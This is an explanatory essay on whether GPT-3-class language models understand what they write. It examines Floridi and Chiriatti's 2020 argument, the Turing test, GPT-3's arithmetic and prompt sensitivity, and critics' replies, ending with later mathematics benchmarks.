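# Do GPT-3-class language models understand what they write? Floridi and Chiriatti's argument and its critics

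## How does GPT-3 produce text, and what is meant by meaning and understanding?

GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI presented in May 2020, is a large language model, a neural network that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* that it could translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit sums without special training for any of these tasks, and that readers had difficulty telling its news articles from human ones. Later that year, the philosopher Luciano Floridi and Massimo Chiriatti argued in the journal *Minds and Machines* that GPT-3 does not understand anything it writes. Philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have debated the claim since, but people who ask whether GPT-3 "means" or "understands" anything are often asking different questions.

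### How the text comes out

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. More precisely, the model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fixed procedure splits the text into tokens before the network processes it, and not always where a linguist would. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, note that the procedure for GPT-4, a later model, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". GPT-3 handles "940" as one token but "941" as two, "9" and "41", which largely explains why such models have trouble with long sums. GPT-3 has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens.

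Suppose someone types "Madrid is the". The network computes a score for each token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. For simplicity, assume there are only four possible tokens, with these made-up probabilities: "capital" 0.60, "largest" 0.25, "best" 0.10 and "only" 0.05. The program then draws one at random according to these probabilities, so "capital" has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen. If it draws "capital", it adds that to the text and repeats the computation on "Madrid is the capital". Now "of" might get 0.95. If "of" is drawn, the next candidates might be "Spain" at 0.93, "the" at 0.06 and "Portugal" at 0.01, and drawing "Spain" finishes the sentence. If the first draw had been "largest", the later probabilities would have been different, because each step depends on all the text so far, including what the program has written.

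A setting with the name temperature controls how often the draw strays from the favourite. If uᵢ is the score of token i and τ is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

At τ = 1 this gives the ordinary probabilities. A smaller τ stretches the gaps between the scores, so the favourite gains. A larger one shrinks them, and the outsiders catch up. For the four candidates after "Madrid is the", the formula gives:

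| Next token | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| capital | above 0.99 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| largest | below 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| best | below 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| only | below 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |

Temperature also changes the chance of a false statement. "Portugal" is drawn about once in 13 times at τ = 2, once in a hundred at the ordinary setting, and about once in 8,700 at τ = 0.5. Lower temperatures make this error rarer, but Jurafsky and Martin explain why people rarely set the temperature near zero. Always choosing the top token produces generic text that tends to repeat itself, and the same prompt gives exactly the same string every time. Plain random drawing produces strange sentences, because each odd token is rare but there are so many of them that some get chosen. In practice users settle somewhere in between, so any single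 answer from GPT-3 is one of many it could have produced.

The scores come from a network with 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. OpenAI set these parameters by training the network on text. The network receives a passage from the training text and produces probabilities for the next token. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually comes next. If the passage continues with "capital" and the network gave that 0.60, the penalty is 0.51; if it gave 0.05, the penalty is 3.00. The procedure adjusts all the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats this with more text. Brown and colleagues trained the network on 300 billion tokens, mostly from a filtered crawl of the web, with some from books and English Wikipedia. Ordinary use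 after training doesn't change the parameters, and only the latest 2,048 tokens, roughly 1,500 words, can affect what comes next.

### Prompts, base models and what came later

The text that a user supplies is the prompt. GPT-3 in 2020 was a base model, meaning that it was trained only to continue text. A base model continues a prompt rather than treating it as a question or a request. For example, in OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, the prompt asks GPT-3 to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences. GPT-3 continued with more requests, to explain gravity, relativity, the Big Bang and evolution to a six-year-old. Although useless as a reply, this is a sensible continuation, since a page that contains one such line may well be a list of them.

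Users therefore learned to write prompts that make an answer the likeliest continuation. One way is to put "Q:" before the question and "A:" after it. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, which asks who wrote *The Origin of Species*, "Charles" then gets a high probability, and once "Charles" is in the text, so does "Darwin". Another way is to put worked examples before the question. On a set of factual questions called WebQuestions, Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 answered 14.4 per cent correctly with no examples, 25.3 per cent with one, and 41.5 per cent with a larger batch (for most tasks between 10 and 100). The model's parameters were identical in all three runs. On another set, TriviaQA, the gain was much smaller, from 64.3 to 71.2 per cent, and they suspect that WebQuestions has an unusual style which the examples helped to convey. A wrong answer from a base model can therefore come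 from a gap in what it learned or from a prompt that did not make the right answer likely, and this applies to Floridi and Chiriatti's results too.

The systems of 2026 also go through post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI did this to GPT-3, keeping the same architecture and training the model further on people's judgements of which outputs were better. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes current systems as also able to take in images and, through a surrounding program, run code, search the web and respond to the results.

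### What people ask when they ask about meaning

When GPT-3 samples tokens that form the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain", we can ask at least five different questions about whether the sentence means anything.

*Linguistic meaning* is what a sentence means in its language, regardless of who or what produces it. For example, "Paris is the capital of France" would mean the same thing if a faulty printer had printed it. This is the easiest sense of meaning to attribute to GPT-3's output.

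*Speaker meaning* is what someone intends to communicate by uttering a sentence. Suppose a traveller has booked a flight to Barcelona for an appointment at an embassy, and a friend remarks that Madrid is the capital of Spain. The friend means that the traveller has booked the wrong flight, although the literal meaning of the sentence doesn't include this. Linguists call the study of such meaning pragmatics. Van Duijn and colleagues trace its foundations to the philosopher Paul Grice, who described unspoken rules of cooperation, such as giving as much information as the conversation needs, that listeners use to work out what a speaker means. Speaker meaning requires an intention, so the question about GPT-3 is whether there is any intention behind the sentences it produces.

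*Reference* is the relation between a word, or an internal state, and the thing in the world it is about. "Madrid" normally refers to the Spanish city, but in a letter from Iowa it may refer to a small town of the same name, which would make "Madrid is the capital of Spain" false. Reference also differs from linguistic meaning. "Madrid" and "the capital of Spain" refer to the same place today, but they have different meanings. Between 1601 and 1606, when the Spanish court sat in Valladolid, "the capital of Spain" referred to Valladolid, while "Madrid" still referred to Madrid. One question about GPT-3 is what, if anything, makes its "Madrid" refer to the Spanish city.

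Meaning can also refer to the *content of internal states*. A woman who believes that Madrid is the capital of Spain is in a state that is about Madrid and can be true or false, and she is in it even when she is silent or asleep. GPT-3 also has internal states, which are the long lists of numbers that pass through its 96 layers before it produces a token. Whether any of these states is about Madrid in the way her belief is depends on what happens inside the network, and the text it produces does not settle the question.

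*Understanding* is the loosest of the five terms. Someone who understands the sentence can at least infer that Barcelona is not the capital, recognise the same claim in other words, and choose the right flight. One view counts anything with enough of these abilities as understanding the sentence. Other views require more, for instance that the abilities come about in the right way, or that someone consciously grasps the thought. Two people can agree on everything GPT-3 can do and still disagree about whether it understands, because they hold different views of what understanding requires.

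The answers can differ within a single case. A Polish actor who knows no English might read "Madrid is the capital of Spain" aloud from phonetic notes. The sentence has its usual linguistic meaning, and "Madrid" presumably still refers to Madrid, but the actor does not understand the sentence and is not trying to tell anyone about Spain. He may well believe that Madrid is the capital of Spain, because he learned it in Polish at school. If so, he has an internal state with the same content as the sentence he cannot understand.

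### Syntax, semantics and grounding

Syntax is the form of expressions and the rules for combining them. "Madrid the of capital Spain is" breaks the rules of English syntax. "Madrid is the capital of Portugal" follows them and has the same structure as the true sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain." These two sentences differ in their semantics, which is what the expressions mean.

Philosophers of mind often use "syntax" to mean any handling of symbols by their form alone. A pocket calculator, for example, adds by rearranging patterns according to rules that don't refer to what a number is. The objection that a program has "only syntax" is therefore about processing symbols without using their meaning, not about grammar. GPT-3 starts from form in this sense, because the network receives each token only as a position in a vocabulary list. Much of the dispute is about whether training on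 enough text can get from there to semantics.

Grounding is whatever connects symbols or internal states to the things they are about, rather than only to other symbols. Imagine learning Spanish from a Spanish dictionary alone, without pictures. Every definition leads to more Spanish words. Someone who has walked around Madrid has a connection to the city that the dictionary does not supply, though philosophers disagree about which connections count and whether text can carry them second-hand. (Linguists also say "grounding" for the signals by which two people in a conversation check that they have understood each other. Jurafsky and Martin use the word mainly in this way, and it is a separate topic.)

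### The Turing test

The mathematician Alan Turing made the best-known proposal for judging a machine by its conversation in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He thought the question "Can machines think?" too meaningless to discuss and replaced it with a game. In the first version, a man and a woman sit out of sight and answer typed questions from an interrogator, who has to work out which is which. The man tries to mislead the interrogator and the woman tries to help. Turing then has a machine take the man's part and asks whether the interrogator goes wrong as often as before. The questions may be about anything. In one of Turing's examples, the interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764 and, after about half a minute, gets the answer 105621, which is wrong by 100, as a person's answer might be. Turing predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that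 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of making the right identification after five minutes.

Later versions of the Turing test usually drop the man and the woman and ask the interrogator to tell a human from a machine. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) had people hold five-minute conversations with a human and a program at the same time and then say which was the human. When prompted to adopt a humanlike persona, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was judged to be the human 73 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. The figure for Meta's Llama 3.1, with the same prompt, was 56 per cent. GPT-4o was judged to be the human 21 per cent of the time, slightly less than the 23 per cent for ELIZA, a chatbot from 1966 that works by simple word substitution.

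Whether such a result shows understanding depends on whether behaviour is enough. Turing saw that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking and still lose the game, because its thinking is unlike ours. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block raised the opposite worry, that a machine could converse well without being intelligent, using an imaginary machine now called Blockhead. As Millière and Buckner retell it, a large and clever team has written in advance a good answer to anything a judge could ask, and the machine only looks the answers up. Its conversation is as good as an adult's, but most philosophers would still refuse to call it intelligent. GPT-3 cannot literally be a lookup table of this kind. With 50,000 tokens there are about 4 × 10⁸⁴ different strings of eighteen tokens, more than the usual estimates of atoms in the observable universe, and 175 billion parameters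 cannot hold an entry for each. But large networks do memorise a great deal of their training text, as Millière and Buckner stress, so any one good answer may be little more than a stored passage.

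## What did Floridi and Chiriatti argue?

In *GPT-3: Its Nature, Scope, Limits, and Consequences* (2020), Floridi and Chiriatti use a mowed lawn to illustrate that different processes can produce the same result. Either Alice or a robotic lawnmower called Ambrogio cut the grass. They differ in their bodies, in what goes on inside them and in how they behave, yet nobody can infer "with full certainty" from the lawn which of them mowed it.

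### Reversible and irreversible questions

The paper borrows the term "reversible" from computing, where it describes a process whose input we can work out from its output. A NOT gate, which turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1, is reversible because if 0 comes out, 1 must have gone in. An XOR ("exclusive or") gate takes two inputs and outputs 1 when exactly one of them is 1.

| First input | Second input | XOR output |
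|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

If the output is 1, the inputs were either 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, and we can't tell which from the output. We can still rule out the other two rows of the truth table, so even an irreversible process can leave partial evidence of its inputs.

Floridi and Chiriatti then treat a question as the process and its answer as the output. They think we cannot tell from the answer whether a human or a machine responded to three kinds of question: mathematical (what is 2 + 2?), factual (what is the capital of France?) and yes-or-no (do you like ice cream?). They consider these questions irreversible, even when the answers are wrong. Other questions, which they call semantic, may reveal the source, because answering them takes a grasp of meaning and context and "perhaps even experience" of both. Their examples are how many feet you can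 fit in a shoe and what sorts of things you can do with a shoe.

The division between reversible and irreversible questions depends on the words "with full certainty". *Imitating Imitation*, an online reply to the paper, points out that no inference from observation meets that standard. Even the shoe question would be irreversible, since a bored or playful person might also reply with nonsense. If an answer only has to make one source more likely than the other, many factual questions become reversible. In Jones and Bergen's Turing tests, judges did especially well when they took a witness's ignorance as a sign of humanity, because a language model tends to know things that most people don't. The division works better as a rule of thumb about what the machines of 2020 did badly.

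Floridi and Chiriatti expected the rule to become outdated. They say that semantic questions expose machines "at least until now", and that this could change as people adapt more of the world to what computers can do. GPT-4.5's success with Jones and Bergen's judges suggests that the change is well under way, although the judges seldom asked semantic questions. They made small talk in 61 per cent of the games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 per cent. They rarely said something strange to see the reaction, although this was one of the most reliable ways to identify the human.

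### What passing and failing the Turing test mean

If only some questions are revealing, the result of a Turing test depends on what the judges ask. One of the two authors was a judge when a chatbot named Eugene Goostman took the test. (In 2014 some people announced, wrongly, in the authors' view, that it had passed.) He recalls a journalist asking it whether it believed in God and whether it liked ice cream, yes-or-no questions that a machine could get through by tossing a coin.

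Floridi and Chiriatti argue that even a well-run test can show only that a machine is not intelligent. They treat passing as necessary for intelligence but not sufficient, so a machine that fails is not intelligent, while one that passes may or may not be.

The lawn-mowing example supports rejecting the inference from passing the test to being intelligent (P → I). Ambrogio may mow as well as Alice, but that does not make the robot like her in body or mind. Block's lookup machine supports the same conclusion about conversation. The mowing example does not support the claim that an intelligent machine would pass (I → P), however, and the paper gives no other argument for it. Turing doubted this claim when he allowed that a thinking machine might lose the game, but he set the worry aside because it would not matter if a machine won. For Turing, then, passing was informative and failing left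 the question open, which is almost the reverse of Floridi and Chiriatti's view.

Floridi and Chiriatti's reading fits Floridi's broader thesis that AI decouples solving a problem from needing intelligence to solve it. They present GPT-3 as the latest example of this decoupling.

### The three tests

Floridi and Chiriatti first show how well GPT-3 writes, using a trial version. They gave it the opening sentence of *Sanditon*, Jane Austen's unfinished novel. In that sentence a carriage overturns on a rough lane, and GPT-3 went on to describe the accident's effects on the passengers. The story differs from Austen's, but they thought it a reasonable guess from one sentence. They also gave it the first four lines of a sonnet by Dante, in Italian, and found the continuation "intriguing".

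The sonnet reminded them of the neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, whom Turing had quoted. Jefferson said in 1949 that a machine would equal a brain only if it wrote a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt. Floridi and Chiriatti suspect that GPT-3's verses would not have troubled him, because his point was about how a poem comes to be written. They then report three tests.

In the mathematics test, GPT-3 correctly answered 6 when given "solve for x: x + 4 = 10". Given "solve for x: x + 40000 = 100000", it answered 50000 instead of 60000.

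**Semantics.** The prompt was "tell me how many feet fit in a shoe?", followed by a stray closing quotation mark. GPT-3 continued with a story, which the paper shows as an image and *Imitating Imitation* transcribes. A boy says he doesn't know and asks how many, and a man replies that it is ten. The boy asks how many inches there are in a yard, and the man again says ten. The boy then asks why, if there are ten feet in a shoe and ten inches in a yard, the man is asking him about feet and shoes. Floridi and Chiriatti call this "irrelevant bits of language". They refer readers to Kevin Lacker's *Giving GPT-3 a Turing Test* (2020) for a longer trial, in which the results were more mixed. Lacker began each session with five sample questions and answers. GPT-3 correctly answered that a toaster is heavier than a mouse and a car heavier than a football player, but also answered that a pencil is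 heavier than a toaster and that the sun has one eye.

**Ethics.** The prompt asked "what do you think about black people?", again with a stray quotation mark. The output reads like an interview report about a man who says black people are fine and he has no problem with them, but he doesn't want to be around them. He admits to using racial slurs and thinks little of it because he grew up hearing them. The text breaks off mid-sentence. Floridi and Chiriatti had expected something like this from a model trained on human writing. They add that GPT-3 regularly endorsed stereotypes in other trials, which they do not reproduce, and joke sadly that it had passed a "racist Turing Test".

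Floridi and Chiriatti conclude that GPT-3 is "an extraordinary piece of technology" but no more intelligent, conscious or perceptive than "an old typewriter". The comparison must be about whether there is any mind behind the output, since GPT-3 can solve x + 4 = 10 and a typewriter cannot. They also dismiss the idea that GPT-3 is the beginning of a general artificial intelligence as "uninformed science fiction".

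### Two arguments

The paper never sets out its case against understanding step by step. It contains the materials for two arguments, which are easy to run together because they reach the same conclusion. One starts from the answers:

1. Anything that understands the question of how many feet fit in a shoe will respond to it sensibly.
2. GPT-3 did not respond to it sensibly.
3. So GPT-3 does not understand the question.
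4. The question is a fair sample of the language that GPT-3 handles.
5. So GPT-3 does not understand the language it handles.

The other starts from the way GPT-3 works:

1. GPT-3 produces text only by using statistical patterns in how words occur together.
2. Nothing that produces text only in this way understands it.
3. So GPT-3 does not understand the text it produces, however good the text is.

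In the argument from answers, step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2. Step 4 is weaker because it generalises from a single question, and Lacker's results count against it. On Floridi and Chiriatti's view of the Turing test, a correct answer about mice and toasters cannot prove that GPT-3 understands. But it does show that failures like the one with the shoe are not the general rule. Once a model answers such questions well, step 2 is false, and the argument no longer supports any conclusion about whether that model understands.

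The argument from processing does not have this weakness, and the paper relies mostly on it. Well before they report any test, Floridi and Chiriatti write that GPT-3 continues a prompt "without any understanding", just as Google's search engine handles queries without understanding them. When they discuss the shoe question, they say GPT-3 writes something irrelevant because it lacks understanding and has only a "syntactic (statistical) capacity to associate words". The argument from answers would instead have to infer the lack of understanding from the irrelevant output.

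If the argument from processing is sound, the tests are unnecessary. Its premises are about how GPT-3 works and what such a process can amount to, so GPT-3's answers can neither strengthen nor weaken it. If GPT-3 had produced 60000, "one", and a thoughtful remark about race, only the argument from answers would have failed. The bad answers do serve a practical purpose. Floridi and Chiriatti follow each test with advice to "confused people" who might misuse GPT-3, telling them to do sums with a phone app, rely on common sense to interpret a text, and consult their own moral compass.

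Floridi and Chiriatti's case therefore depends on the second premise of the argument from processing, that nothing working only by statistical patterns can understand. They support it mainly by comparing GPT-3 with a search engine, a robotic mower and a typewriter, which most readers already believe understand nothing. The mower shows that two very different processes can have the same product, but showing that only one of them could involve understanding would require a separate account of what understanding is. The first premise, that GPT-3 works only by statistical patterns, is also less secure than it looks, because of the word "only". OpenAI trained GPT-3 to predict the next token, but we can't tell from that alone what the network came to compute in order to predict well.

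The mathematics test fits neither argument. Floridi and Chiriatti have already classed mathematical questions as irreversible, even when the answers are wrong, so by their own account "50000" could equally have come from a person. If they were instead measuring the ability of a system they already knew to be GPT-3, the test shows that it is bad at sums with large numbers, which has little to do with understanding. The phone app they recommend would get both equations right, though nobody thinks it understands algebra.

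The ethics test has a similar problem, because bigots understand what they are saying. In joking about a racist Turing Test, Floridi and Chiriatti acknowledge that people write such things. The output is a reason not to take moral advice from GPT-3, but not evidence that it fails to understand.

### What they grant to the text

Floridi and Chiriatti still see value in GPT-3's output. They say that it writes better than many people, and they call its products "good, semantic artefacts", meaning manufactured things that carry meaning. Their examples include translations, summaries, minutes, recipes and newspaper articles. *The Guardian* had recently printed an essay under GPT-3's name, which the newspaper's editors had assembled from the best parts of eight outputs. Floridi and Chiriatti agree with critics who found this misleading, but they say it doesn't make the system less effective. Much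 of the paper's second half discusses how cheap, mass-produced writing will affect jobs, advertising and the news.

So they deny that GPT-3 understands its text but accept that the text is useful and has linguistic meaning, in the sense introduced earlier. These positions are consistent, since a recipe can make a good soup even if nobody understood it while it was being produced. However, Floridi and Chiriatti do not discuss where the meaning comes from if GPT-3 cannot supply it.

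### Other reactions in 2020

The claim that GPT-3 had no mind was already familiar by 1 November 2020, the date on Floridi and Chiriatti's paper. For the typewriter comparison they cite W. D. Heaven's July article in *MIT Technology Review*, *OpenAI’s new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good—and completely mindless*. Heaven likened GPT-3 to a scrapbook of snippets from the internet, but admitted that what goes on inside it "isn't clear". Philosophers were more divided. At the end of July, the blog Daily Nous published *Philosophers On GPT-3* (2020), nine short essays by Zimmermann, Askell and colleagues. Shannon Vallor argued there that understanding is a lifelong social labour of building and repairing a view of the world, which a model with no history of its own cannot do, however clever a single output is. Like Floridi and Chiriatti, she argued from processing, but she gave a reason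 for the premise and they do not. David Chalmers agreed that the training was mindless, but thought it might still lead to general intelligence. He left open whether GPT-3 understood anything, given that it never connects its words to perception or action. Floridi and Chiriatti mention the symposium in a footnote but do not answer Chalmers. In the comments, one reader objected that several contributors had declared GPT-3 mindless without much argument and without looking at the rich internal representations it builds of each word.

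Marcus and Davis (2020) published the most similar paper, *GPT-3, Bloviator*, in August. Like Floridi and Chiriatti, they combined examples of GPT-3's failed answers with a claim about how it processes language, but they drew on a much larger set of trials. *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* lists all 157 tests with the settings used. In one, a thirsty person with a cold pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice and drinks it, and GPT-3 continued, "You are now dead." Marcus and Davis concluded that GPT-3 learns how words relate to other words and nothing about how they relate to the world. They allowed it "the dimmest sense" of what words mean, which is slightly more than Floridi and Chiriatti did. They also reported that GPT-3 correctly answered that the mixture was safe when a longer prompt set the problem as a multiple-choice question.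 They answered the objection that this proves GPT-3 had the knowledge all along by arguing that a user cannot know in advance which wording will work.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that GPT-3 "sometimes makes very silly mistakes". In December, the language technologist Robert Dale welcomed his candour in *GPT-3: What's it good for?* (2020), but objected that a mistake requires an intention, and that GPT-3 has none. If Dale is right, the story about the boy and the shoe may not be a failed answer, because GPT-3 may not have been answering a question.

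## Did their three tests show that GPT-3 lacks understanding?

The tests consist of four prompts: two equations, the shoe question and the question about black people. Floridi and Chiriatti print what GPT-3 wrote after each prompt, but they don't give the temperature or the number of continuations they generated, or say whether the printed ones were typical. Christopher Blunt points this out in *Imitating Imitation*, where he also gives reasons to doubt Floridi and Chiriatti's conclusion from each test.

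The missing details matter because GPT-3 draws its tokens at random. If a model answers the shoe question sensibly four times out of five, someone who asks it once still has a 20 per cent chance of getting nonsense, and can't tell from that one answer whether the model ever gets the question right. The temperature also affects the odds.

### The shoe question

Blunt mainly objects to the stray quotation mark at the end of the prompt. On the web, a quotation mark after a question usually ends a line of speech in a story or news article, so a base model is most likely to continue the story, as GPT-3 did.

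Blunt had no access to GPT-3, so he tried the same prompt on its predecessor GPT-2, which is less than a hundredth of the size. The first two continuations were scenes with dialogue. One is set in a shoe shop, and in the other a man replies that it depends on which shoe you're wearing. Without the stray mark, GPT-2 produced less dialogue but still treated the line as part of a longer text. When he wrote "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, GPT-2 answered "One" on the first attempt and credited the answer to the writer H. L. Mencken.

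Blunt also defends the story. "Feet" and "yard" each have two meanings, and he reads the exchange between the boy and the man as wordplay that would suit an absurdist play. This is generous, since a determined reader can find a joke in almost any accident. But the output is weak evidence about whether GPT-3 understands, because Blunt sees a pun in what Floridi and Chiriatti consider irrelevant language, and nobody had decided beforehand what would count as a good continuation.

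Floridi and Chiriatti don't say what answer they wanted when they asked how many feet fit in a shoe. "One" is the obvious candidate, but a foot is also a unit of length, and most shoes are a little shorter than that. Blunt reports that his cat has fitted all four feet into one of his shoes. Floridi and Chiriatti also didn't put the question to any people, so we have no human answers to compare with GPT-3's. Blunt suggests a fairer test for a system that continues text, which is to ask GPT-3 and some people to each write a web page containing the prompt, and see whether readers can pick out the pages that people wrote.

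GPT-3 itself does better on the shoe question when the prompt makes clear that it should answer. Given only the question, it can produce irrelevant text. If an instruction to answer questions comes first, "one" becomes the most likely continuation. The instruction doesn't mention feet, shoes or numbers, so the connection between them has to come from the network.

A model can give a correct answer without understanding the question, however. Blunt also got GPT-2 to answer "one" by starting with two other questions, how many cats fit in a car and how giraffes can perturb a lion, and giving "One" as the answer to both. GPT-2 gave the same answer to the shoe question, then invented more questions with that answer, including how many hours there are in a day. A program that copied the previous answer would have done as well. The result with the plain instruction is better evidence, because the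 prompt didn't contain the answer.

Sceptics can reply to this much as Marcus and Davis did about the grape juice. One good prompt shows that GPT-3 can produce the right answer, but not that it can do so reliably. Someone who knows how many feet go in a shoe will answer correctly however the question is worded, and will also know how many hands go in a glove.

The reply is good, but it applies equally to failures. One bad continuation shows only that GPT-3 can produce a bad answer. To find out where GPT-3 stood between these two, a tester would need many wordings, many continuations of each, related questions about gloves and hats, and a group of people answering the same questions. Floridi and Chiriatti report a single continuation of a single prompt, and the prompt had a typing error that changed what kind of text it appeared to be. Their argument from answers depends on GPT-3 having failed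 to respond sensibly to the question, but it is doubtful that GPT-3 was responding to the question at all.

### The question about black people

The ethics prompt also ended with a stray quotation mark, and the result was similar. The man in the interview makes the racist remarks, and the narrator only reports them. Blunt compares the passage to a journalist's or a police officer's record of an interview, which can quote a racist without endorsing him. Whether publishing such a passage would be wrong depends on where it appears and why.

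Blunt then gave GPT-2 a question about black people and printed the first four continuations without selecting them. To his surprise, the speaker is black in two of them, and one of these speakers says that black people tell better jokes than most whites. The comparison is weaker than he suggests. He calls his prompt the same as the original, but the versions he prints start with a capital letter and lack the quotation mark, and two of them have "think of" instead of "think about". By his own argument, such small differences can change what follows. GPT-2 is also a different model, so we can't use its continuations to judge how often GPT-3 would have produced the racist interview.

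Blunt accepts that the research on stereotypes in language models supports Floridi and Chiriatti's larger concern. GPT-3 can also produce narration that presents racist claims as fact. Even the invented interview may reveal something about the training text. Writing that contains the question "what do you think about black people?" usually touches on racism, as he says, and a model trained on it will tend to do the same. Measuring that tendency takes many continuations, because one interview can't show whether the model continues this way nearly always or only rarely.

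### What GPT-3 could do with numbers

The equation with the large numbers exposed a weakness that OpenAI had already measured. Brown and colleagues had tested GPT-3 on sums of different lengths, and Blunt compares their results with the single wrong answer of "50000".

| Type of problem | Correct answers from GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Three-digit subtraction | 94.2% |
| Three-digit addition | 80.2% |
| Four-digit sums | about 25% |
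| Five-digit sums | about 10% |

To solve x + 40000 = 100000, GPT-3 had to subtract a five-digit number from a six-digit one. Based on OpenAI's figures, anyone should have expected a wrong answer.

GPT-3 correctly answered 94.2 per cent of Brown and colleagues' 2,000 three-digit subtraction problems, or 1,884 of them. There are 810,000 ways to pair one three-digit number with another, and ordinary web pages and books do not work through them all. When Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 problems, they found only two with an answer. The search may have missed problems written in an unusual way, but it would have had to miss nearly all of them for memory to explain the score. Nobody had built a calculator into GPT-3, so training it to predict text had somehow produced a way of subtracting.

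Blunt adds that a smaller version, with 13 billion parameters, got only 50 to 60 per cent of two-digit problems right and about 10 per cent of three-digit ones. He suggests that GPT-3 had formed a small mathematical model inside the language model, a kind of ability its predecessors lacked. He uses the arithmetic against the statement in Floridi and Chiriatti's abstract that GPT-3 "does not do what it is not supposed to do". If they mean that GPT-3 fails at things it should be able to do, they contradict their own remark that nobody designed it to pass these tests. If they mean that it can do only what its makers intended, the arithmetic looks like a counterexample.

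The result matters most for the argument from processing, whose first premise is that GPT-3 works only by following statistical patterns in how words occur together. If "statistical patterns" includes a method for subtracting numbers that the model has never seen subtracted, the term covers much more than which words appear together, and it is less obvious that no system that works this way could understand. If the term doesn't include such a method, GPT-3 does something besides following statistical patterns, and the premise is false.

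It would still be too much to say that GPT-3 had learned to add and subtract. If it were using the method children learn at school and occasionally slipping, its 80 per cent success rate on three-digit addition would mean getting each digit right about 93 per cent of the time, and it should then have solved about 69 per cent of five-digit sums. It solved about 10 per cent. The awkward way GPT-3 splits long numbers into tokens may account for some of the gap. What it had learned worked well for short numbers but broke down quickly for longer ones, which puts it somewhere between remembering answers and having a general method.

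### Reversibility as a probability

Floridi and Chiriatti's division between reversible and irreversible questions changes if we ask how probable each possible source of an answer is instead of demanding certainty. In a Turing test, we try to infer from the answers whether the respondent is human, much as psychologists use questionnaires to infer a hidden trait. In both cases, some questions are more informative than others.

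Suppose that before the question is asked, a human and a machine are equally likely to be on the other end. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the answer came from a human is

P(human | answer) = P(answer | human) / [P(answer | human) + P(answer | machine)]

Here P(answer | human) is the share of people who would give that answer, and P(answer | machine) is how often the machine would give it. The starting probabilities are both one half, so they cancel. The figures in this table are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

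| Question and answer | Given by humans | Given by the machine | Probability of a human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoe question, sensible answer, weak machine | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.90 |
| Shoe question, sensible answer, better machine | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Obscure trivia question, correct answer | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.02 |
| "Do you like ice cream?", "no", coin-tossing machine | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.17 |

The first row is the situation Floridi and Chiriatti had in mind. The machine rarely answers sensibly, so a sensible answer is strong evidence of a person. In the second row the machine has improved, and the same answer is now almost no evidence either way. A judge could still learn more by asking more questions. If the answers are independent and each has the same probabilities, nineteen sensible answers in a row would bring the probability of a human back up to 0.90.

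The other two rows use questions that they class as irreversible. Only one person in fifty can answer the trivia question, but the machine nearly always can, so a correct answer is strong evidence that the machine gave it. The last row uses Floridi and Chiriatti's coin-tossing machine. Most people like ice cream, so a "no" is more likely to come from the coin. A "yes" would still give some information, though it would raise the probability of a human only to 0.64.

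Mathematical questions can also help to show whether an answer came from a person or a machine. The zeros that confused GPT-3 make the sum easy for people, who need only take 4 from 10, so GPT-3 is more likely than an adult to answer "50000". Any kind of question can help if people and machines tend to answer it differently, and the most useful kinds will change as machines change.

But identifying the source of an answer doesn't show whether that source understands it. We can often tell a British writer from an American one by the spelling of "colour", although both understand the word. The formula doesn't take into account how an answer was produced. In the trivia example, the machine gives the better answer. In the second row, the two sources are nearly indistinguishable, which could be true whether both understand the question or only one does.

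Floridi and Chiriatti hold that answering a semantic question takes understanding. Blunt asks which answer would demonstrate it. He asks whether "one" would be enough for the shoe question, and whether someone asked what you can do with a shoe could just say that you can wear it or throw it at a seagull. He doubts that a short answer could ever demonstrate understanding, because a language model will produce any such answer if the prompt leads up to it.

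### The same tests on later models

Some mathematics tests for language models are now much harder than x + 40000 = 100000. FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research organisation Epoch AI, contains 300 questions. According to Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?*, they range from upper-undergraduate level to problems that challenge winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Epoch AI gave 23 of the questions to eight teams of outstanding mathematics students and subject experts, who had four and a half hours and could use the internet. OpenAI's o4-mini model did better than the average team, but not as well as all the teams combined.

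Scores have risen quickly since. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives a starting point of 2.0 per cent for its 2025 forecasts and a final result of 40.7 per cent. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports 94 per cent by September 2026. He had forecast 32 per cent for the end of that year, and most other forecasters had expected less. Models have also solved problems that mathematicians had not. Epoch AI's *AI in math* lists a new benchmark, announced in September 2026, of 68 problems that were still unsolved in August.

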